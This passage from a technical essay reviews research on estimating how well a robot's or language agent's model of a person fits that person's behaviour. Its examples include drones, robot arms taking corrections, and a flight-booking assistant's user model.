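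The results in the other two settings were weaker. With a complete model, the researchers expected the cautious drone to be less efficient, but it did about as well as the others on both measures, and estimating β neither helped nor hurt. With the unknown goal, all three drones kept similar distances, so estimating β saved time but did not improve safety. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the method made flights safer in both settings where the model was incomplete.

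The comparison also leaves out fixed values of β between the two extremes. A drone with β fixed at 1 might have gained some of the same advantage without estimating anything.

Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020; first published online in 2019) extended the work in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*. They analysed the method's safety in more depth by connecting it to reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a moving system could reach. They also flew a small quadcopter in the same space as a pedestrian. They claim only that the drone's paths avoid collisions, "to a good approximation", with a high probability that the user chooses.

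### More people and other kinds of model

Predicting several people at once is harder for a drone because people move around one another, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) leaves out these interactions and models each person with their own goal and their own β. If two people swerve to avoid each other, their steps fit the model badly, so β falls for both and the drones give them more room.

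The planner combines the risks by multiplying the chances of missing each person. If the chance of hitting each of two people is 0.6%, the combined risk is about 1.2%, which exceeds a 1% limit even though neither individual risk does. Bajcsy and colleagues demonstrated the system with two quadcopters and two people, but they present the idea that low confidence will compensate for the missing interactions as a hypothesis. It appeals to anyone who wants a simple human model, since β would compensate for whatever the builder leaves out.

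Nakamura and Bansal showed that β can be used with a human model that doesn't include goals. Their model is Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how a driver will steer and accelerate, with an estimate of the uncertainty in each prediction. They divide the variance of each prediction by β, so β = 1 leaves the prediction unchanged and β = 0.25 doubles its standard deviation.

This is the same mathematical operation as in the noisily rational formula, which raises every probability to the power β and rescales the results. A builder can therefore apply β to any model that outputs probabilities for what a person will do next, including one that nobody can read as a list of goals. With such a model, a low β gives even less of a clue about what the model is missing.

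In one of the driving scenarios, a human driver makes a U-turn that the network does not foresee. Without β, the automated car recognises the turn too late and crashes into the other car. With β, it detects the possible collision two seconds earlier and stops before the stop line. This single scenario does not show how often the earlier warning would come in time.

Computing speed limited all these systems. The drone had to update its forecast before the person had moved far, and Lu and colleagues note that earlier robots moved slowly and handled at most two people. Their system infers the goal and β together, but instead of doing the full calculation, it runs 8,192 simulated futures per person in parallel on a graphics processor. For each future, it draws a goal and a β according to their current weights, then draws the person's steps one at a time. In a timing test with ten goals and five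 values of β, the system produced about 125 forecasts a second for one person.

They tested it on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, where up to five people walked between randomly chosen goals. With five people, the system still made 11 forecasts a second, and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. Its planner tolerated more risk than the drone's, adding a large penalty wherever the chance of a collision reached 10%, ten times the limit that Fisac and colleagues used.

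Even so, the robot was too cautious at first. With several people in the room, the forecasts of their movements filled most of the free space, and the freezing problem returned. Lu and colleagues fixed this by adding information from the camera to the human model. When the camera detected that someone was standing still, the robot stopped predicting that they might suddenly walk off. This narrowed the forecast without increasing the risk the robot accepted.

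The robot also had near-misses with people, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and what people did. They don't report how many there were or compare the results with those from a fixed β. Their experiment is good evidence that a robot can now estimate model confidence quickly enough for a busy room, but it doesn't show how much the estimate improves safety.

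People in the room also often changed course because of the robot. The human model assumes they won't, so someone who steps out of the robot's way can look like someone the model doesn't fit.

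## Building a model of a user that can be found wrong

To estimate β as a robot does, a language agent would need a user model that makes numerical predictions about what the user will do or write. Most assistants have no such model. What they have learned about a user is spread through the language model's internals and shows only in the next reply. A few recent projects have given language models beliefs about a user that a developer can read and check.

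### Agents with explicit beliefs about a user

The standard test in this work is a flight-booking assistant. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), language models recommended flights to simulated users over five rounds. In each round, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A user can prefer high or low values of each feature, strongly or weakly, or not care about it. Five settings for each of four features make 625 combinations, and excluding the one with no preferences leaves 624 possible users.

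For comparison, the researchers wrote a conventional program, the Bayesian Assistant, which starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after every choice. On new sets of flights, it picked the user's favourite 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, while guessing would give 33%. The language models barely learned from the user's choices. After five rounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 51% and GPT-4.1 Mini 42%. Google's small Gemma 2 model scored 37% after both the first round and the last, and giving it 30 rounds instead of five didn't help. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The models tested here are old now, but the habit behind their scores is easy to recognise.

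Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of each of three small models. One version learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight, and the other from the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on right answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
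| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Wrong guesses taught more than right answers, probably because the Bayesian Assistant's guess always follows from the evidence so far, whereas the right answer may depend on a preference that nobody could have inferred yet. The training also carried over to a simulated web shop with real products, where it raised Gemma's accuracy from 54% to 73%. Qiu and colleagues had no Bayesian Assistant for the shop because they found the range of possible preferences too large and too hard to specify.

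To check how well a user model fits, a builder has to find out what the language model believes about the user, and the simplest way is to ask. Qiu and colleagues had the simulated user ask the assistant questions, such as how much it thought the user cared about price on a scale of 1 to 5, and a separate program used the answers to choose flights. Untrained Gemma scored 48% this way, which was better than when it recommended flights directly, but the two methods agreed on fewer than half of the flights. Training on the Bayesian Assistant raised the agreement to 81% for Gemma and Llama but only to 35% for Qwen. A fit estimate based on Qwen's stated beliefs would therefore mostly test a user model that Qwen wasn't using to recommend flights.

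The alternative is to examine the models' internal activity. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to read the Bayesian Assistant's current beliefs from this activity in the same models. The probes worked best from the middle layers onwards. The Gemma model that had learned from the Bayesian Assistant agreed with it on 84% of recommendations, compared with 69% for the model that had learned from right answers.

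A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also edited the model's beliefs. They took the average internal activity for users with a given preference, such as a strong taste for cheap flights, and blended it into a conversation with a different user. If the model acts on its beliefs, its recommendation should change exactly when the new belief calls for a different flight. Gemma trained on the Bayesian Assistant scored 77% on this test, which gives equal weight to cases where the flight should and shouldn't change. The version trained on right answers scored 52%, close to chance. The edit had to cover eight layers and dozens of positions in the text, and changing a single spot had no effect, so a builder could not read the user model from any one place.

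The trained models also put more probability on their top choice than the Bayesian Assistant did, so the researchers had to raise β to 4 in the assistant's formula to compare the two. If a user model is too sure of its predictions, the user's ordinary choices will look like surprises, and a fit estimate built on the model's raw probabilities would fall too easily.

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, had the model write down its beliefs as it asked questions. Their teacher is again a conventional program. It keeps a "variational" belief, meaning the closest match to the true Bayesian answer within a simpler family of distributions, and asks the question predicted to be most informative. They recorded the program working on three kinds of puzzle and trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce its questions and written beliefs.

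| Task | Llama before | Llama after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a film (rank of the pick, 0 is best) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Working out three hidden logic circuits | 0% solved | 93% solved | 100% solved |
| Finding a secret word | 32 guesses | 3.4 guesses | 2.3 guesses |

Writing the belief down helped a lot when the final decision needed some calculation. A model that had learned only the teacher's questions and decisions recommended the user's favourite film 8.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for one that also wrote out its beliefs. The written belief is also useful to builders because anyone can inspect it between turns. The skill was narrow, though, as models trained on two of the puzzles did no better than untrained ones on the third.

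### Unsure, but only among the listed answers

In all three projects, the agent's hypotheses always include the true one. Qiu and colleagues drew every simulated user from the 624 that the Bayesian Assistant considers, and Tsvilodub and colleagues kept that set. Li and colleagues' film viewers have eight tastes, each with a weight between 0 and 0.9, and their secret word is always one of 40. These agents can represent uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, but not the possibility that none is.

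It is easy to think of people they would miss. The 624 flyers score a flight by adding up its features, so they can prefer the earliest or latest departure, but not one around midday. The film weights are never negative, so no feature of a film can put a viewer off. A preference for early departures would almost fit the traveller with the medical appointment. It would explain why they turn down overnight flights, and the error wouldn't show until the assistant offered them a 5 a.m. flight, which they would also turn down.

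The Bayesian Assistant's version of Bayes' rule also makes no allowance for user error. If a hypothesis would have led to a different choice from the one the user made, its probability drops to zero, as in the noisily rational model with an infinite β. If the user's choices rule out all 624 hypotheses, the rule divides by zero, and the resulting crash would be the only possible sign of misspecification. Often the program would not crash, because five rounds of three flights allow only 243 different sequences of choices. With 624 hypotheses available to match them, someone who picks flights at random will fairly often appear to have definite tastes.

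Real people were harder to predict. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 participants to state their preferences and then choose flights, and the choices matched the stated preferences about 60% of the time. Someone who followed their stated preferences 40% of the time and otherwise chose at random would match them equally often. Every system's accuracy fell, and the language models trained on the Bayesian Assistant outperformed it. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the models handling noise better, which is consistent with their results when they made simulated users choose badly some of the time.

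But noise is only one possible explanation for that 60%. Participants may have misjudged their own preferences when they filled in the questionnaire, or had preferences that no weighted sum could express, such as for a midday departure. Their choices would keep deviating from the model in the same direction, and treating them as noise would repeat the mistake of treating the traveller's refusals as random. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested users who made one or three of their choices at random. With three random choices, the models agreed with the Bayesian Assistant less often. But the researchers measured agreement, not whether anything in the model indicated that the user's choices no longer made sense.

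Li and colleagues found a case of misspecification by accident. In about 2% of the word games, their model mistakenly crossed the secret word off the list in its written notes, leaving only wrong words. The model then repeated one guess until the game ended, although every answer it received showed that the guess was wrong. Its teacher had never made this mistake, so the training records had no example of what to do next. Li and colleagues point out that the written belief includes no measure of confidence, so the model neither flags nor repairs a corrupted list.

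The obvious repair is to add an entry for "none of these". Suppose the Bayesian Assistant put 95% of its starting probability on the 624 users and 5% on a catch-all that gives each of the three flights an equal chance. If ten of the 624 users still fit after five rounds, the catch-all has about 1% of the probability. If one still fits, it has 12%, and if none does, it has 100%. This is the drone's method with two values of β, infinity and zero. The program would no longer crash, and the probability it gives to the 624 users would start to fall before all of them were ruled out.

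### A neutral model to compare with

The catch-all works because the possible actions are limited. A user picking one of three flights has three options, and a walker's movements are bounded too, so in both cases β = 0 gives every option an equal chance. But nobody can list the messages that a user might write. A uniform distribution over all 20-word strings from a vocabulary of 100,000 would give each string a probability of one in 10^100, and almost all of the strings would be gibberish. Any user model that expects English would predict messages far better than that, so the assistant's confidence in it would never fall.

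Nakamura and Bansal's method of raising a model's probabilities to the power β has the same problem. Applied to a language model one word at a time, it amounts to changing the "temperature" setting, and as β approaches zero the predicted message becomes random words. A wider spread of steering angles is a reasonable way to represent a driver whom the car can't predict. But a user whom an assistant has misread still writes ordinary sentences, just about something the assistant didn't account for.

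So β = 0 ought to stand for an ordinary user about whom the assistant knows nothing in particular, and a language model can play that part. The builder has it calculate the probability of the user's message twice. The first calculation includes the user model: this traveller cares about price, duration and airline, and the flight on offer suits them. The second leaves the user model out and serves as the neutral model. Both have to predict the same words, so most of what makes a sentence improbable, such as its length and phrasing, cancels out in the comparison:

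odds on the user model after = odds before × exp(log-probability under the user model − log-probability under the neutral model)

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of its user model, or odds of 9 to 1. The traveller then writes that they can't face a consultant after a night on a plane. This message has a log-probability of −42 under the user model and −36 under the neutral model. The difference of 6 makes the message about 400 times as likely under the neutral model, so the odds in favour of the user model fall to about 1 to 45, or about 2%.

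That is a large change for one sentence to cause, and it probably overstates the evidence, because the words in a message are not independent. Once the traveller has mentioned the consultant, the night and the plane are more likely to come up. A perfect language model would account for this, but real ones do so imperfectly. A quirk of style that the user-model prompt handles badly may also slightly lower the probability of every word under that prompt. A common precaution is to count only a fraction of the difference.

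| Fraction of the difference counted | Belief in the user model afterwards |
|---|---|
| All of it | 2% |
| Half | 31% |
| A quarter | 67% |
| A tenth | 83% |

At a quarter weight, the assistant still considers its user model more likely right than wrong, but at full weight it considers the model almost certainly wrong. The right fraction can't be determined from the message alone. A builder would have to collect past conversations in which someone had established whether the assistant understood the user, then choose the fraction at which the user model is right about two thirds of the time when the assistant states 67% confidence in it.

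The choice of neutral model also matters. One that reads the whole conversation, including a passing mention of the appointment, may predict the objection. If the user model predicts worse than this neutral model, the assistant has left out of the user model something that the underlying language model had already processed. A neutral model built from unrelated small talk is a weak baseline, because nearly any user model that includes information about flights would predict better.

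The comparison is also only relative, so it has the same weakness as Yang and Zhu's coin example, where strong support for one hypothesis did not show whether it was true. Suppose the traveller's next message is very improbable under both models, with a log-probability of −80 under the user model and −79 under the neutral model. Even at full weight, the message lowers a 90% belief in the user model only to 77%. To catch this, the builder needs an absolute check. The user model could generate a few hundred replies of similar length. If hardly any are as improbable as the real message, something is wrong with the user model, however badly the neutral model did.

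A more ambitious version keeps β and its whole range of values:

P(message) ∝ P(message under the neutral model) × exp(β × value of the message to the person)

When β is 0, this gives back the neutral model, as it should. It also eases the problem with paraphrases, because ten wordings of one reply share the probability the neutral model gives that reply, so adding more wordings doesn't make the reply more likely. But someone has to assign a value to every message.

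Alternatively, the builder can avoid the problem by sorting replies into a few kinds, such as accepting, asking for detail, asking for changes and rejecting. Giving each kind an equal chance is then meaningful again, and the drone's arithmetic applies directly. But this treats "no" and "no, I'm seeing a consultant in the morning" as the same observation, even though the second contains the answer.

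Under any of these schemes, a user's silence can be weak evidence that the user model is right. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) tests agents on simulated users with awkward habits, such as leaving an agent's wrong inferences uncorrected. With such a user, silence is about as likely when the user model is wrong as when it is right, so it should hardly change the estimate. An assistant that counts every unchallenged assumption as a success will grow more confident in its user model even though the user has never confirmed it.

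No published study seems to run the full method in a language agent, estimating β from what a user writes, updating it every turn and acting more cautiously when it drops. One could easily exist, since new work on language agents appears so quickly. The closest work may be a study of users whose requests go wrong because they misunderstand the agent.

### Telling a goal from a belief

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from the current account and triggers overdraft fees. The customer hadn't mentioned the card or the date because they took it for granted that the chatbot would pay that way.

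Sikes and Sreedharan tested four open-weight models on planning puzzles with the same structure. Each model received the agent's real situation, the user's mistaken picture of it and the plan the user expected the agent to follow, and had to list everything the user wanted. Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model, got the whole list right in 52% of puzzles about planetary rovers but only 12% of those about satellites. None of the models asked a question unless prompted to, but this is weak evidence that they tend not to ask, since the instructions had asked for an answer. Telling the models to ask questions greatly improved their results on some kinds of puzzle.

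These models were given the user's mistaken beliefs. An ordinary assistant has to infer both the beliefs and the goals from the same few replies, and there is a theoretical reason to doubt that it can. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a set of goals and a "planner", which turns goals into actions and includes the person's biases and false beliefs. They prove that any goals are compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the goals are. More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even when we know what the person would do in every situation.

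The noisily rational formula gives a small example. It uses only the product of β and value, so a traveller who wants cheap flights and has a β of 1 behaves exactly like one who wants expensive flights but has a β of −1, and so tends to choose against their own wishes. Researchers routinely rule out negative values of β. They are surely right to, but they could not have learned this from ticket purchases alone, however many they observed.

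Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't favor the sensible explanation of a person's behavior. A full account of human wishes and failings is longer than a description of someone who has no goals and just behaves this way, and longer than a description of someone whose only goal is to do exactly what they do. The account with every goal reversed, and a planner that reverses them back, is about as short as the sensible one. Description length depends on the programming language, and someone could rig a language so that the result fails, but they make a good case that it holds in any reasonable one. They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone can't supply.

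The travel assistant has a milder form of this problem. A traveller who wants a night's sleep and one who wrongly thinks overnight flights land too late would answer most offers the same way.

| Offer | Wants sleep, knows the dates | Wants a low price, misread the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap overnight flight | Refuses | Refuses |
| Overnight flight with another airline | Refuses | Refuses |
| Dearer flight that lands this evening | Accepts | Accepts |
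| Cheap overnight flight, with the landing time pointed out | Refuses | Accepts |

Neither the first three offers nor an estimate of β can distinguish these travellers. If neither explanation is in the hypothesis set, β falls by the same amount for both. If the builder adds only the misread date, the assistant's model will fit the sleepy traveller very well, and its confidence will rise even though it is wrong about what that traveller wants.

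The last offer works because the assistant has changed what the traveller knows. The assistant still has to assume that someone who hears the landing time will believe it and act on it. People routinely make this assumption about one another, and it usually serves them well, but a builder has to put it into an assistant.

### Asking the agent how sure it is

This approach is complex, and a builder might reasonably prefer to ask the assistant how confident it is, which takes one extra line in the prompt. Whether self-reported confidence could replace a fit estimate depends on whether it is informative and whether it drops when the assistant is wrong.

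There is good evidence that a language model's confidence affects its behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers. They measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the answers, then asked the same questions again and allowed the models to decline. Low confidence strongly predicted which questions a model would decline. Shifting Gemma's internal activity towards the pattern typical of confident answers made it decline less often, and shifting it the other way made it decline more often. Confidence that the models put into words, from "no chance" to "almost certain", also predicted declining, but it was worse than the probability-based measure at separating right answers from wrong ones.

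So a model's confidence can affect what it does, but the evidence that models notice their own new mistakes is much weaker. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four open-weight models of 7 to 15 billion parameters solve maths problems and report their confidence after every step. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then located the first wrong step in 2,017 flawed solutions. At that step, the models' average confidence that they were still on track was between 95% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, confidence barely distinguished correct work from faulty work, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56. Confidence fell by ten points or more at about 9% of first errors in the Llama model and at fewer than 2% in the other three.

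Larger models seem to predict their own success more accurately, though they still overestimate it. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their chance of success before attempting command-line tasks, such as configuring a server. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models at this work, overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on another. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38 and 41. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. The same predicted chance of success can therefore correspond to quite different success rates in different models, so a builder who swaps one model for another would have to check the predictions again.

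All three studies concern tasks with a right answer. None of them elicited a model's confidence that it had understood its user, which is what a fit estimate expresses. An assistant can correctly predict, with 95% confidence, that a booking will go through and still book a flight the traveller doesn't want.

Even a well-calibrated assistant would need the right question. If it considered only its three hypotheses after the two refusals, it would be correct to report a 63% chance that the traveller was avoiding the first airline. It would be better to ask how likely it is that the main reason is missing from the list. Unlike the drone, a language model could suggest such a reason itself, because it has read about people who want to sleep before a hospital visit. It is unclear how accurate such answers would be, and Theron's results are a reason not to assume that doubt will arise when it is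 needed.

Theron also found that the models can use doubt from outside to recover from errors. When he replaced the confidence rating at the faulty step with 10%, the models reached the right answer 4 to 23 percentage points more often than when he replaced it with 95%. A builder could deliver a fit estimate in the same way, by calculating it outside the language model and inserting it into the conversation as text. However, the same low rating after a correct step made models abandon good work and cut their success by up to 23 points. If a model gained and lost at those highest rates, a warning would have to be right about half the time for the gains to offset the losses. That accuracy is hard to guarantee when the estimate can be 2% or 67% depending on a single scaling factor.

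## What to learn from a correction the model cannot explain

When an agent's model explains a user's correction badly, learning from the correction in the usual way can make things worse. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot arm because it is carrying a cup too close to her. The robot's model includes the cup's distance from the table but not its distance from people, so when her push happens to lower the cup, the robot keeps it low for the rest of the task.

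To solve this, they had the robot infer from each push both what the person wants and whether any preference in its model could explain the push. They extended this method in 2020.

### Wasted effort as a clue

People rarely push a robot arm harder than they need to. The easiest way to lower the cup is to push straight down. If someone pushes mostly sideways and lowers the cup only a little, they have used a lot of effort for a small change in height, so they probably wanted something else.

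Bobu and colleagues turn this idea into an estimate of β. The robot works out how the push changed the features it knows about, such as height above the table. Then it calculates the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount, and compares the two:

β = k ÷ (2λ × (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest push))

Effort is the square of the push's strength, k is the number of independent ways the person can push, and λ sets how strongly people in the model avoid effort. Suppose a person can push only down or sideways, so k is 2, and λ is 1. A push of 3 units down and 4 sideways has an effort of 9 + 16 = 25. Pushing 3 units straight down would have lowered the cup just as far with an effort of 9, so the person wasted 16 and β is about 0.06. If the sideways part had been half a unit, the waste would have been 0.25 and β would have been 4.

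The drone built up its estimate of β over many footsteps, but this robot makes a fresh one from each push. The robot then converts β into a probability that the push was explainable, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. That probability scales how much it learns:

new weights = old weights − α × P(explainable) × change in features

The weights are the costs that the robot attaches to each feature, and α sets the size of an ordinary learning step. If a push brings the cup closer to the table, the change in distance is negative, so the cost of distance rises and the robot plans a lower path. When the push is certainly explainable, this is the standard rule for learning from corrections. When it is 10% likely to be explainable, the robot learns a tenth as much, and at zero it learns nothing. (In the full rule, the probability also depends on how well the changed features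 fit the new weights, so the robot has to solve for both together.)

The travel assistant could scale its learning in the same way. The traveller's first refusal raised the probability that they avoid the airline from 10% to 58%. If the assistant had thought there was only a 30% chance that the refusal was explainable, it would have raised the probability by only 30% as much, to about 24%.

### What happened when people pushed the robot

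Bobu and colleagues tested whether β separates the two kinds of correction by asking 12 people to correct a moving robot arm once per run. Each person tried to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from their body. The robot did not learn during these runs. Afterwards, the researchers repeated the analysis with different sets of features known to the robot, so the same push could count as explainable in one analysis and unexplainable in another.

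β was significantly higher for explainable pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). For unexplainable ones it was close to zero. Those pushes still changed the features the robot knew about by a noticeable amount, which is why a robot that learns from everything picks up false preferences. The test compares averages, however, and a robot has to judge one push at a time. Explainable pushes produced a wide range of β values because some people pushed more efficiently than others, so a clumsy push can look like an unexplainable one.

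Another 12 people corrected an arm that learned as they pushed. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in two others. The robot's model included the relevant feature in one task of each pair. Everyone tried both a robot that always relied on its model and one that estimated β, without knowing how either worked.

The main measure was regret, the difference in features between the robot's path and the ideal path. When the robot's model lacked the relevant feature, estimating β reduced regret (p = 0.001). When the model included the feature, estimating β made no detectable difference (p = 0.9991), so the extra caution did no measurable harm. Participants noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046). They reported no significant difference in whether it completed the task as they wanted (p = 0.35) or understood how they wanted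 it done (p = 0.46), but a study of 12 people could easily miss a modest difference.

With this method, a robot whose model leaves out the angle of a cup should be able to avoid learning something false when a person straightens the cup, but it won't learn to hold the cup upright.

Language agents also make unwanted changes when they respond to a correction. *Seq@K* (2026), which tests models over several rounds of feedback, found that a revised answer can address all the latest feedback and still fail because it breaks something that was right before. For example, if a user complains about the time of a flight, a travel assistant might find a daytime flight that costs three times as much.

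### Two ways to misjudge a correction

Bobu and colleagues found two situations in which the estimate is misleading. They used a related method in which a person guides the arm through a whole task, in this case moving a cup from a shelf to a table past a laptop. The robot considers 19 mixtures of three preferences (moving efficiently, staying near the table and avoiding the laptop), each with nine possible values of β. They collected 12 demonstrations for each of four scenarios.

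Two scenarios went largely as hoped. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right preference, and the other two came too close to the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot's model did not cover, β was low for every mixture.

In the third scenario, people again protected their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of their routes also stayed well away from the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. It had mistaken the effect of a missing feature for that of a known one, much as an agent could mistake a traveller's wish to sleep for a taste for early departures. Other people took the shortest route around their bodies and ignored the laptop, and β was low for those routes. When the robot combined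 all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was lower than in the laptop scenario, although it still slightly favoured the laptop explanation.

More demonstrations help only if some of them break the correlation. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) try to break it deliberately in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* by keeping the robot's motion fixed and moving an object. In one test, a cup stood next to a laptop, and only the laptop mattered. None of their four models learned this from corrections to the arm, and all four learned to avoid the area where the two objects had been. When the researchers moved only the laptop, one model learned roughly the right preference and two others avoided too wide an area. The researchers made these edits themselves, so ordinary users might find it harder to choose edits this informative.

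The travel assistant ran a similar test by accident when it changed the airline and kept the overnight flight.

The fourth scenario involved a feature already in the robot's model, the cup's distance from the table. The robot added up this distance along the whole path, so the best demonstration by its measure would lower the cup to table height at once and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural to them. One such demonstration did not clearly favor any explanation, but all 12 together favored the right one. Here β was low because people demonstrated the feature differently from how the robot defined it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing preference from a wrong assumption about how people act on their preferences.

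People may also demonstrate a feature poorly because they are paying attention to something else. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, therefore give each feature its own β. If the cup stays upright in every demonstration but its distance from the laptop varies, the robot infers that the person paid attention to the cup's angle but not to the laptop. It can't tell from the demonstrations whether the laptop is unimportant or the person had too much to think about, so it names the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

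In a 12-person study, people's demonstrations improved what the robot learned by about 2% of the possible range when the robot first named the feature it was missing. Demonstrations made the result slightly worse when people had no guidance or had watched the robot's attempt first. The gain is small, and the robot in the study always named the right feature, which it could not do reliably in practice.

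### When almost any reply has an explanation

Bobu and colleagues warn that adding hypotheses, an obvious response to these failures, can produce a set that explains almost any single input. The warning applies especially to language agents. A language model asked why someone refused a flight can suggest that they dislike the airline, fear flying at night, want a meal, distrust small airports or are waiting for a sale. At least one suggestion will usually fit, so the agent's model will appear to explain the user well.

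The table gives a rough calculation of the chance that at least one wrong explanation fits every reply so far. It assumes, for illustration, that a wrong explanation has a one in five chance of fitting any particular reply by luck.

| Wrong explanations considered | After 1 reply | After 3 replies | After 5 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 55% | 3% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 27% |

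A couple of extra replies are enough to show which explanations are wrong when there are only three, but with a thousand, the assistant can't be confident even after five replies. The calculation also assumes that each reply is a separate test, and five refusals of similar overnight flights are nearly the same test repeated.

A language agent can at least avoid counting the same evidence twice. If it invents an explanation to fit a refusal, that fit is not evidence for the explanation. The agent should test the explanation by using it to predict the next reply, preferably to an offer where other explanations predict a different reply.

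### Letting the user name what is missing

If the assistant disregards both refusals, it goes back to recommending the cheap overnight flight. The user needs the assistant to learn what its model of them lacks.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for help when β falls below a threshold. To teach it about a laptop, the person places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable, then repeats this from other positions and in other directions. A small neural network learns the new feature from these movements. The robot adds the feature to its model with a weight of zero, then reinterprets the original push.

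The traveller identifies the new feature directly by mentioning the need for sleep. Suppose the assistant adds this explanation with a starting probability of 20%, lowers the other three so that the total stays at 100%, and assumes that someone who wants to sleep would refuse an overnight flight 95% of the time. It can then reconsider the two refusals with the new explanation included.

| Explanation | Before the traveller explained | After adding sleep |
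|---|---|---|
| Cares most about a low price | about 9% | 0.5% |
| Cares most about a short trip | about 28% | 2% |
| Avoids the first airline | 63% | 4% |
| Wants a night's sleep | not in the model | 94% |

Reinterpretation removes most of the false belief about the airline, which would otherwise affect later recommendations. The 94% deserves trust mainly because the traveller gave the reason. An assistant that came up with the sleep explanation itself after seeing the refusals would have calculated the same figure, but would still need to test it.

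Some agents already revise their hypothesis sets in this way. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model proposes new user goals after each round of dialogue and removes those that no longer seem likely or relevant. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) combines words with actions and finds that each clarifies the other. The traveller's sentence explains their earlier refusals, and their later choices would show whether landing at 11 p.m. leaves them enough time to sleep.

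Other systems accept free text and then discard whatever does not fit a fixed list. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) includes a film recommender whose instructions allow a language model to record only a title's type, year and genre. A user's complaint that the films are too long fits none of the three. Connecting a language model to a list like this closes the hypothesis set again, even though users can write anything.

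Many replies don't give a reason. Effort, the robot's clue, is weak evidence here, because "no" takes the same effort whatever the reason, and a long reply may come from a talkative user. It might still help when someone writes more than a known preference would require. For example, a traveller who disliked the airline could say so without mentioning a doctor. *Seq@K* and the other studies of language feedback did not test this idea.

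An agent can also check whether a reaction is clear before learning from it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) prompts a model to decide first whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result, and only then to give a score. Sarcasm, hedging, settling for something, silence and thanks for the effort all count as unclear. This check resembles the robot's separate estimate of whether a push is explainable, but a clear verdict can still have a cause outside the user model, as the traveller's clear refusals did.

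### Learning from many follow-up messages

An agent that has known a user for some time can look for a pattern across that user's corrections. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) does this without listing any preferences. For each past conversation, it takes the difference between the language model's internal activity during its first reply and during a reply written after the user's feedback. It averages these differences across conversations and adds a scaled copy of the average to the model's activity when the same user asks something new. If the user keeps asking for shorter answers, the average should push the model towards a shorter answer next time.

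Averaging is necessary because a single follow-up is ambiguous. The user may be correcting a fact, moving on to the next part of a task or changing the subject, and whichever it is, the model may still have misunderstood them. Wang and colleagues assume that these differences mostly cancel out while a lasting preference remains.

The test of the method used 40 simulated users built from public LinkedIn profiles, each of whom held 60 conversations with each of two Qwen3 models. A third model, given a user's profile, then compared answers on new topics. The best setting raised the smaller model's Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, from 1364 to 1605, and the larger model's from 1342 to 1592. Gains of that size correspond to winning about 80% of comparisons with the original model.

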